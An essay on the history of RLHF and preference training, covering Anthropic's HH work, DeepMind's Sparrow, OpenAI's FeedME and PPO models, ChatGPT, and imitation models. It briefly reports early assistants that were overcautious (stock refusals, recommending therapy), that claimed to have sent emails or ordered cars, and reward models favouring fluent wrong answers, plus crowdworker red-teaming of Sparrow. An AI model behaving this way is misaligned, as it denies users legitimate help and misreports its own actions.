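Anthropic dropped demonstrations altogether. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from a context-distilled model and went straight to comparisons and reinforcement learning. They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They chose open conversation as the task because it is familiar and covers almost anything.

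A crowdworker typed a message, saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation, usually for about four rounds. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for how well they wrote rather than how often they agreed with Anthropic's staff, and the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

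| Model that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model with best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Reinforcement-trained models | 22,000 | 0 |

The comparisons in the last row came from what Bai and colleagues called online training. About once a week for five weeks, they trained a new preference model and a new policy, gave the policy to the crowdworkers, and added the resulting comparisons to the data. Each new policy supplied more high-scoring answers, which were rare in the earlier data. The online comparisons were also harder to predict. The final preference model correctly predicted workers' choices 74 percent of the time on the first set of data and 67 percent on the online set.

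To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, Anthropic's researchers trained two policies on helpfulness datasets of the same size, about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset came entirely from the context-distilled model, and the other was an even mix of all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. Since a third of the mix came from best-of-n sampling, the experiment shows that comparing better answers helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on the weekly updates.

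Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers, whom Anthropic had hired to compose ideal replies, 56 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues rightly advised caution about this result. Many of the writers' questions were easy, and, oddly, a model trained only for helpfulness beat the writers just 51 percent of the time, although crowdworkers normally found it more helpful than the finished assistant. The result also isn't directly comparable to InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate against its supervised model, because Anthropic never trained a supervised model on demonstrations.

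### What changed with size

RLHF lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters on standard language tests, in some cases severely. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some. Bai and colleagues' answer to whether RLHF harms a large model's abilities was "an almost-categorical no".

The largest InstructGPT model did lose ability. The two studies' results differ partly because Anthropic's average left out translation and the reading tests on which InstructGPT lost most. But both studies included HellaSwag, and reinforcement learning alone lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model on it, while Anthropic's large models improved. Anthropic listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that helps large models, and this may account for the difference. The safer conclusion is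 that a large model does not necessarily get worse at multiple-choice questions.

Anthropic also relied much less on the KL penalty. It set the coefficient to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 from the reward. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They found a regularity in how far the policy moved without much restraint:

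$$\text{gain in reward} \propto \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training. By this rule, doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence. Their explanation is that a small change of size $\delta$ to a policy changes its average reward in proportion to $\delta$, but its divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when training starts. If so, most of the training took place while the policy was still close to the model it started from. They tentatively suggested that reinforcement learning in this range may mostly select among things the model could already do. OpenAI believed the same about InstructGPT.

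### Helpfulness against harmlessness

OpenAI had put helpfulness first when it trained InstructGPT. Anthropic trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two goals conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, presumably because a good plan is more helpful than a refusal to someone who asks how to commit a robbery.

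Some early policies were too cautious. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Refusing is easy to learn and already scores near the top for harmlessness, while being helpful takes skill, so training pushed harmlessness too far before helpfulness had improved much. And because workers in the harmlessness task always chose the worse response, conversations deteriorated, and the preference model rarely saw a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to dissuade the user. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

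The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger preference models less. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for the smallest model and 1.5 percent for the largest.

Problems with honesty were harder to fix. The preference models scored a fluent but partly wrong account of American presidential elections, with several errors, much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Workers weren't expected to check facts, and they often chose responses with links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues doubted that human feedback was the best way to make models honest.

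### Rules at DeepMind

DeepMind addressed the conflict by asking people narrower questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) introduced Sparrow, which answers factual questions in conversation and can quote evidence from Google Search. They built it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and wrote 23 rules for it, including "Do not offer financial advice" and a ban on claiming to have feelings. They argued that people must judge whether a conversation went well, because no program can compute this, and that people judge well only if the question is clear.

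Raters picked the best of several responses from Sparrow, and DeepMind used their choices to train a preference reward model. In a separate task, raters saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. DeepMind used these reports to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation.

The narrower questions produced better data. Agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged whether a conversation was harmful in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that took the rule as an input also detected violations better than a general safety classifier trained on the same 538 conversations.

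When answering, Sparrow writes four responses without evidence and four with it, and shows the one with the highest combined score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + e^{\bar R}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

$R$ is the response's preference score, $\bar R$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule $i$. Taking the $n$th root makes each rule count for rather little, so a modest gain in appeal can outweigh a clear violation. If there are 23 rules, and the rule model estimates a 99 percent chance that a response breaks one of them and no chance that it breaks any other, the rule factor is $0.01^{1/23}$, or about 0.82. This response ties with an average one that breaks no rules if its preference score is 0.45 above the average, which means that people would choose it over the average one 61 percent of the time.

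Sparrow also provides evidence on how reinforcement learning compares with copying the answers people liked, a question the InstructGPT experiment left open. DeepMind trained a supervised model on responses that raters had preferred and on responses from conversations where no rule was broken, so the model drew on the same judgements as the reward models. Reinforcement learning then started from that model. The table shows how often raters found an answer given with evidence both plausible and supported by that evidence.

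| Model | Without choosing among eight | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised model | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

Using the reward models to choose among eight candidate responses added 19 points to the supervised model's score. Adding reinforcement learning raised it by another 2 points, which is within the margin of error. On this measure, the reward models helped far more when used to choose responses than when used for training. Still, combining the two methods gave the best results of all the models on both preference and rule-following, and raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in only 8 percent of conversations.

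Sparrow had some failures that the 8 percent figure doesn't show. It did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice, for which DeepMind had collected less data. Training on preferences alone made it break rules more often, a conflict Anthropic had also found. Reinforcement learning also increased bias in the aggregate, which rules about a single conversation would not catch. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no lean toward stereotypes, Sparrow's average bias score on ambiguous questions about people rose from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently because it had become less likely to say that it didn't know.

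DeepMind published sample conversations but not the system. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules needed substantial expansion and refinement before real-world use.

### Replacing the harmlessness labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic's next method, in which a model guided by written principles replaces crowdworkers in comparing responses for harmlessness. People still compared responses for helpfulness, and Anthropic used those comparisons in ordinary RLHF to train the helpful assistant that the method starts from. For reference, it also trained new models on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

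The paper appeared in December 2022, just after ChatGPT, but Anthropic must have done most of the work earlier. By then Anthropic was treating RLHF on human comparisons as the established method and looking for a cheaper replacement for part of it.

### Would the shift have come without ChatGPT?

The timing is the best argument that reinforcement learning from human feedback would have spread without ChatGPT. Anthropic and DeepMind had both already trained assistants with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default on its paid service. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues observed that several projects had recently adopted similar methods. They saw little reason to deploy a large model without such training, because the trained models were easier to use and no less capable on their tests. They also published their helpfulness comparisons, so that others could train reward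 models without hiring anyone. For any popular product, reinforcement learning also took less compute to run than best-of-n, as Glaese and colleagues pointed out.

Anthropic's and DeepMind's procedures, though, followed OpenAI's summarization study closely, and both groups knew the InstructGPT paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent discoveries would have been. Google, with more resources than any of them, had stopped at filtering and ranking in LaMDA and was still scaling up instruction tuning a month before ChatGPT. That choice was defensible, because Sparrow got most of its improvement in supported answers from ranking, and Bai and colleagues reported unstable training runs and little experience with reinforcement learning on large models. The saving on each reply also matters only to a company with many users, and no chatbot of this kind had many before ChatGPT.

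I think the case for an independent shift is strong for the few laboratories already working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, but weak for everyone else. Anthropic had built its research program around preference models and would almost certainly have used them in a product. Research published by November 2022 had shown some promising results, which made reinforcement learning an option for Google's products and for smaller developers, but gave them no reason to hurry.

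## What OpenAI shipped, from filtered imitation to ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling models trained with reinforcement learning later than most accounts suggest. The InstructGPT models that OpenAI made the default on its paid service in January 2022 had learned by imitation, from demonstrations and from model answers that labelers had given the top score. The first model it is known to have sold after training with PPO came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. InstructGPT's commercial success for most of 2022 is therefore evidence for the value of careful fine-tuning, and only indirectly for that of reinforcement learning.

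### Three methods under one name

In its January announcement, OpenAI described demonstrations, rankings, a reward model and PPO, reported how much labelers liked "the resulting InstructGPT models", and wrote that these models were now the default. The models on sale were not the ones from the paper, though readers naturally concluded that they were. OpenAI explained in a footnote that customers were getting updated versions, which had learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication.

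The description came in a documentation page called "Model index for researchers", which listed how OpenAI had trained each model. ("Davinci" was OpenAI's name for its largest size.)

| Model | Available from | Pretrained model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022, as the default | GPT-3 | FeedME |
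| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO, on dialogues |

OpenAI also said in the announcement that the InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year. So it used the name for models trained on demonstrations, models trained with FeedME, and, in the paper, models trained with PPO.

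The index also showed that text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002, not GPT-3. Code-davinci-002 belonged to a newer series called GPT-3.5, a name OpenAI had not used in public before. Anyone who compared GPT-3 with text-davinci-002 during 2022 was therefore comparing two different pretrained models as well as two kinds of training, probably without knowing it.

The mistake about the training method was easy to make and spread quickly. *A kinder gentler language model*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that InstructGPT was available through OpenAI's paid service and that its developers had used reinforcement learning. Researchers who tested "InstructGPT" through that service in 2022 were probably testing FeedME models too. If so, the small model's frequent failure to remove offensive words from a sentence is not evidence of how PPO affects small models.

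### How FeedME works

OpenAI's index defined FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Existing models write answers to a set of prompts, and labelers rate each answer from 1 to 7. OpenAI then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the demonstrations and only the answers rated 7, using the ordinary imitation loss.

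InstructGPT's labelers had already given such ratings, so OpenAI could have reused them to build much of a FeedME dataset. Asked which models had written the answers, Jan Leike said the answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from models that had only been pretrained.

A little algebra shows where the method stands between imitation and reinforcement learning. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the existing models write answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $s(x,y)$ be the chance that a labeler gives it a 7. Leaving the demonstrations aside, a model that imitates the surviving answers perfectly has the probabilities

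$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, s(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, s(x,y')}$$

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z$. FeedME multiplies each answer's old probability by its chance of top marks, while RLHF multiplies it by an exponential of its reward. FeedME therefore has the same ideal result as reinforcement learning with $\log s$ as the reward, $\beta = 1$, and $\mu$ as the reference model.

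Reinforcement learning can shift a model toward highly rated answers much more strongly than filtered imitation does. Suppose the existing models write answer A 70 percent of the time and answer B 30 percent, and labelers give a 7 to one in five A's and three in five B's. Keeping only the answers rated 7 leaves 140 A's and 180 B's out of 1,000 answers, so a model trained to imitate them writes B 56 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. With reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a 7 and 0 for anything else, and used InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the optimum would be a model that writes B essentially every time.

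Repeating the procedure narrows the gap. If labelers rate answers from the new model and OpenAI fine-tunes on the best ones, B rises to 79 percent after a second round and 92 percent after a third. Repeating this often enough would be close to reinforcement learning.

Calculus gives the same picture. Fine-tuning on the surviving answers moves the model in the direction on the left, and basic reinforcement learning with the 1-or-0 reward moves it in the direction on the right:

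$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[s(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[s(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The two expressions differ only in which model generates the answers. Reinforcement learning uses answers from the model being trained, so the data change as the model does, whereas FeedME uses a fixed set of answers that other models generated beforehand.

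The filter also wastes information. It discards an answer rated 6 just as it does one rated 1, and it does not use the rankings. Hard prompts, on which few answers get a 7, contribute little to the training set. Among answers that always get a 7, training does not favor the better ones. And because FeedME has no reward model, a person must rate every answer it uses.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as reinforcement learning. Some consider fine-tuning on a model's own best-rated answers a simple form of it, particularly when the process is repeated. Others reserve the term for methods that assign credit to individual steps in a long answer, or that keep optimizing toward the highest reward. The narrower usage is clearer for OpenAI's 2022 models, because OpenAI trained them on a fixed dataset with an ordinary imitation loss. But some of the answers in that dataset may have come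 from models trained with PPO, in which case FeedME indirectly passed on some effects of reinforcement learning.

### A behaviour blamed on the wrong method

The confusion affected research. In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described how text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Its original title attributed this to RLHF.

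When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered that there was no one answer, often giving each successive token a probability above 99 percent. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the other numbers. Text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of 10 to 70 percent.

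janus found the same narrowing in places where the data could not have contained a stock reply, such as a comic story about a lawyer hired by Google's LaMDA, in which the narrator kept walking out. This suggested that memorized replies to controversial questions were not the whole explanation. Raising the temperature did not restore variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text broke down into nonsense. When janus altered a reply halfway through and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence. There were exceptions, such as prompts that imitated a Python programming session, which made the model's random numbers much more evenly spread.

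Reinforcement learning seemed a likely cause, because it favors the highest-scoring answer over the usual range of answers. Then, in November 2022, several people told janus that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus pointed to OpenAI's footnote, apologized for spreading the error, and admitted discussing these effects of RLHF with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. A reader soon replied with a link to the model index.

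FeedME could have narrowed the answers in several ways. Labelers may give a 7 to a cautious, balanced reply more reliably than to a lively one. The models that wrote the samples may already have been repetitive. The model may also have overfit, since OpenAI had let the paper's supervised models overfit. OpenAI hasn't published enough about FeedME to decide between these explanations. Also, janus compared text-davinci-002 with GPT-3, which was not the model it started from.

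More than two years later, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* (2025), a short forum post, called the episode a definitive case of lying about research. One reply argued that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation made the mistake easy and the company did little to correct it, leaving that to individual researchers. In response, the post's author asked for a single example of someone who had read the documentation correctly before the index appeared, and repeated that OpenAI had lied, or at least been extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022.

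"Misleading" seems fair and "lying" goes further than the evidence. OpenAI did disclose that the method differed, on the same page as the claim. But "slightly different" is a poor description of removing the reward model and the reinforcement learning from a method named after reinforcement learning. The main text presented the paper's results as if they belonged to the product. (The post dates the index to October, but the reader who linked to it under janus's correction described it as just released, and it already covered text-davinci-003, so late November fits better.)

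### What PPO changed in text-davinci-003

Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 started from the same pretrained model, so comparing them should come closer to isolating the effect of PPO than comparing any other pair of OpenAI's products. But their training may have differed in other ways. OpenAI warned in its index that even models trained by the same method might have used different data, because each generally used the best data available at the time. OpenAI also listed only PPO as the method for text-davinci-003, without specifying what supervised training came first.

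Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* (2022) compared the two models within days of the release. Scale had reasons to favor text-davinci-003, because it had supplied the model's human feedback and was promoting its own software for building on such models, but the figures it published were mixed.

| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 250 restaurant and shop reviews by sentiment, with four examples | 91.6% | 87.2% |
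| Average length of a one-sentence summary | 23 words | 42 words |
| Shortest one-sentence summary | 12 words | 32 words |

With examples, the gap on the reviews is 11 out of 250, which could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than text-davinci-002's, and about equal to what text-davinci-002 achieved with examples. Text-davinci-002 would therefore have scored around 60 or 70 percent without examples, depending on whether Scale meant percentage points. The newer model thus relied less on examples, but did not sort reviews any better when both models had them. InstructGPT had shown a similar pattern.

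Scale also had people compare the models' explanations of their classifications. The judges preferred text-davinci-003's in about 75 of 100 cases, even though the older model had an example to follow. They came from Scale's workforce, so some may have helped train the model they were judging. Length may also have favored text-davinci-003, whose summaries of 60 articles were about 65 percent longer. Scale found the extra text usually useful but wordy.

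Scale was most impressed by text-davinci-003's improvement at poetry. The model wrote rhyming poems on request and came closer to iambic pentameter, while text-davinci-002 mostly failed to rhyme. Gwern, a writer who has experimented extensively with these models, recalled similar excitement about ChatGPT's rhymes, but came to regard them as another example of mode collapse. Users complained that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept rhyming when told not to, and even described the rhymed results as unrhymed. Scale requested only poems that should rhyme, so its test couldn't show whether text-davinci-003 could avoid rhyming when asked.

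*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) repeated some of janus's experiments on the new model, text-davinci-003. The model did not settle on 97, and across four prompts for random numbers, no model was consistently the least varied. The story about the lawyer was also weak evidence, because the original GPT-3, run at a low temperature, had a character leave in six of ten attempts too.

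The post's author suggested that the KL penalty had kept text-davinci-003's answers varied, but the penalty did little to keep InstructGPT or Anthropic's assistant close to their original models. Critics objected more convincingly that the experiments measured how predictable the next token is, and a model can vary its words while always telling the same story. One commenter had found text-davinci-003's Japanese verse far less varied than text-davinci-002's. The post's author had tried to measure similarity of meaning but gave up because the measure rated similar texts as far apart. The author added that, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, its next large model, that model's probabilities became less reliable after RLHF. Either kind of training can evidently narrow a model's answers, so narrow answers alone aren't enough to tell which kind a developer used.

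### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI certainly used PPO to train ChatGPT. In its announcement, it described the same three stages as for InstructGPT, with changes to how people produced the data. Some users doubted at first that ChatGPT was trained with PPO, because the web page's traffic labelled the model "text-davinci-002-render".

For the demonstrations, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Because they invented the user's questions themselves, they didn't have to guess the purpose of each one, as InstructGPT's labelers did. They could also draw on replies suggested by a model. Their demonstrations were therefore partly edited model text, which should be easier for a model to reproduce than prose written from scratch. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data to dialogue format and mixed it with the new conversations.

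To collect comparisons for the reward model, OpenAI used conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the chatbot write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. The reward model could therefore learn to score replies in the middle of a conversation, including replies that came after the chatbot's own mistakes.

OpenAI ran this process several times for ChatGPT, but had repeated it only to a limited extent for InstructGPT. The ChatGPT announcement gives no figures for the trainers, conversations, comparisons or rounds, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

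The announcement includes one comparison with InstructGPT, in which both models were asked what happened when Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then answered hypothetically. The example doesn't establish that PPO caused the difference, because OpenAI doesn't identify which InstructGPT model it used. It might have been a FeedME model or one with an older pretrained base. InstructGPT's known tendency to accept false premises may also have come from its training prompts, which OpenAI could have improved with or without PPO.

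### Why OpenAI chose chat

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 podcast interview with Patel, Schulman said that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a web-browsing system. His team decided that the next version should hold a conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and their questions sometimes need clarifying. They built it on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 and soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. Browsing became less important because the model could already answer so much without it.

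Chat also suited the labelers. An instruction-following model had to complete any text "in a nice or helpful way", as Schulman put it, and he thought this confused both the model and the people producing its data. Most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so labelers could make judgements more easily, and the model acquired a more consistent character. If he is right, some of the apparent benefit of the training method came from giving labelers a clearer task.

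Small amounts of data also had surprisingly large effects. Early versions of the chatbot claimed to have sent an email or ordered a car. According to Schulman, roughly 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things largely fixed this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

For a time, chat was a side project to OpenAI's work on instruction following. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the instruction-following data and methods. The resulting models impressed the staff, who forgot about chat for a while, Schulman recalled. The chat team kept working and eventually combined the instruction and chat data.

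This history helps explain why OpenAI expected so little from the release. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history that *MIT Technology Review* published in March 2023, Heaven reported that staff viewed ChatGPT as a research preview. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, saw it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and a way to collect feedback from the public. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, did not want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

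Some employees feared that the chatbot would seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (2023). Willison (2023) quotes an account in which the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. Employees who had already used GPT-4 were poorly placed to judge how GPT-3.5 would look to everyone else.

### How much reinforcement learning contributed

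The argument over ChatGPT's success began in the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). In that post Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, defended the early work on the method, which he had helped to lead at OpenAI until the start of 2021. He argued that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' revenue at that point, because imitation worked nearly as well. A critic replied that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite, since RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Both had a stake in the question, because Christiano was defending his own work and the critic believed that safety researchers had helped start a commercial race by developing RLHF.

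The critic's claim is wrong as stated, because ChatGPT also had a newer pretrained model, dialogue data and a different interface, and fine-tuned models had been on sale for nearly two years. Christiano thought the improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 was real but modest. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy for them to try. He added that the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

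One person in the discussion, who had worked with OpenAI's models on most days for a year, saw a big improvement from plain GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much smaller one from there to text-davinci-003. Another had tried to get convincing dialogue out of text-davinci-002, without much success, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it was released. The two reports are compatible if the later improvement was mostly in conversation, but neither separates the effect of PPO from that of the dialogue data.

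The critic's stronger argument was about control. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers, and the critic thought that writing demonstrations to prevent every such failure would have taken far more work than having people mark down bad replies. Christiano answered that demonstrations specify the wanted behaviour more precisely than rankings do, though training on them works less well. He added that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

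In early 2023 Microsoft released Bing's chatbot, which people called Sydney. The critic cited a rumor that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of OpenAI's RLHF, and took the chatbot's erratic behaviour as proof that supervised training was not an adequate substitute. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, and neither of those was trained with reinforcement learning. If the rumor was true, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly.

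One participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little while preventing many more bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its worst answers. This is the best argument that reinforcement learning mattered, and the comparisons between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 can't refute it, because Scale didn't try to make either model misbehave. In the announcement, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. But it gave no measurements for ChatGPT, and the supervised model had been the least toxic in the InstructGPT experiment.

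Schulman, who knew the training in detail, gave an account that supports neither side completely. Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning, but not with a single round of training on human-written text, which is hard for a model to fit even when it is good. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, a process he described as looking "a bit more like RL". By this account, ChatGPT needed repeated correction of its own answers, and PPO was one way to provide it.

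He also thought that text-davinci-003, or at least a model matching its description, would have come decently close to ChatGPT if given a chat interface. That model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits. Both models were trained with PPO, so the difference presumably came from the data.

The order of events weakly supports the same conclusion. Neither text-davinci-002, available since the spring, nor text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, had caused comparable excitement. The latter was trained with PPO but lacked the chat format and free access. Yet a chat interface was not enough by itself. Khaleej Times notes that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier. ChatGPT probably owed most of its appeal to being a capable pretrained model that ordinary people could talk to for free. Reinforcement learning may have mattered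 more to OpenAI's willingness to release such a model, and to how well it behaved once millions of people began looking for its faults.

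## How preference optimization became the industry default

ChatGPT's popularity gave other developers a reason to build chatbots, but they didn't have to use reinforcement learning. Several of the first groups to respond spent a few hundred dollars training their models to copy OpenAI's answers. Preference optimization, meaning any training on comparisons between answers, with or without a separate reward model, became the norm more gradually. Meta published a detailed account of using it at scale, and Stanford researchers found a way to do it without a reward model or PPO.

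### The launch and the first reactions

According to ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time*, ChatGPT attracted a million users in its first week, ten times the highest guess in OpenAI's staff betting pool. Most of the larger figures came from the Swiss bank UBS. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported the bank's estimate of 100 million monthly active users in January, which would make ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) also gives 57 million users at the end of December and an average of 13 million a day. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

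These figures are uncertain. UBS relied on traffic estimates from Similarweb, an analytics company, not OpenAI's own records. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gave a figure of 123 million, apparently from the same research note. Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, put more trust in a news story citing two people with knowledge of the numbers, who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about 5 million visits a day. The two sets of figures may count users differently, but a site can't have 13 million daily users and only 5 million daily visits, so at least one of those two numbers is wrong.

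The effects of this popularity are harder to establish. ZDNET described Google as rattled. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), a review of the field, attributes several open language models to a race that ChatGPT's release set off, but its first example, BLOOM, came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. The news story that Willison quoted also reported that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Some of the competition had therefore begun before ChatGPT's release.

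Google responded with Bard, which it built on LaMDA. It had trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning, so Bard helps show whether ChatGPT changed Google's methods. *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post that invited the public to use Bard, said only that Google was "using human feedback and evaluation to improve our systems", which could equally describe LaMDA's filtering and ranking. According to Google's overview of Bard, reviewers looked at responses that users had flagged, trained evaluators wrote better ones, and Google fine-tuned Bard on these before improving it further with RLHF. But the overview was still online in April 2024, over a year after the launch, and Google may have revised it by then.

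The record shows that Google adopted RLHF for its chatbot at some point after ChatGPT succeeded. It is plausible to infer that ChatGPT prompted the decision, although Google could also have learned the method from DeepMind's Sparrow. The comparisons between OpenAI's own models don't support Lambert's strong claim that RLHF was the technique that enabled ChatGPT's success. But a company planning a chatbot in early 2023 had little of that evidence, and following OpenAI's published procedure was safer than guessing which parts it could leave out.

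### Copying the answers instead

A developer without OpenAI's labelers could benefit from their work by training on the answers of OpenAI's models. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* this way at Stanford for less than $600. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more. They then used the generated examples to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of pretrained models that Meta had recently released for noncommercial use. In blind comparisons judged by five of the developers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The developers acknowledged that this test was limited, and noticed that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003.

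Two weeks later, a group from several American universities spent about $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the model reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, "according to a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4". GPT-4 had graded each model's answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. But this scale makes models look closer than they are. LLaMA without fine-tuning scored 74 percent of Vicuna's total.

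Both projects used only supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI had used PPO to train the models they copied. The copies could therefore pick up some effects of human feedback without being trained on any human comparisons. A chatbot's style can be reproduced cheaply once another company has paid to develop it, though that company may still have needed the comparisons.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much of ChatGPT's ability other models gain by training on its outputs. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations on ShareGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated the best model's answers as equal or better about 70 percent of the time. But on standard tests of factual questions, coding and a broad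 range of academic subjects, training on more of this text brought little or no improvement over the original LLaMA models, and sometimes lowered their scores.

The crowdworkers had apparently been judging style. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best copy gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely inaccurate. (Gudibande and colleagues had left coding questions out of the human test because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably.) Narrower copying worked much better. Training a model on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of one factual test sharply raised its score on that test.

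These results are evidence against imitation as a way to gain abilities, but not evidence for RLHF. Gudibande and colleagues recommended better pretrained models as the remedy. InstructGPT's training had added little ability either, and judges who prefer a confident, well-organized answer to a correct one would teach a reward model the same preference.

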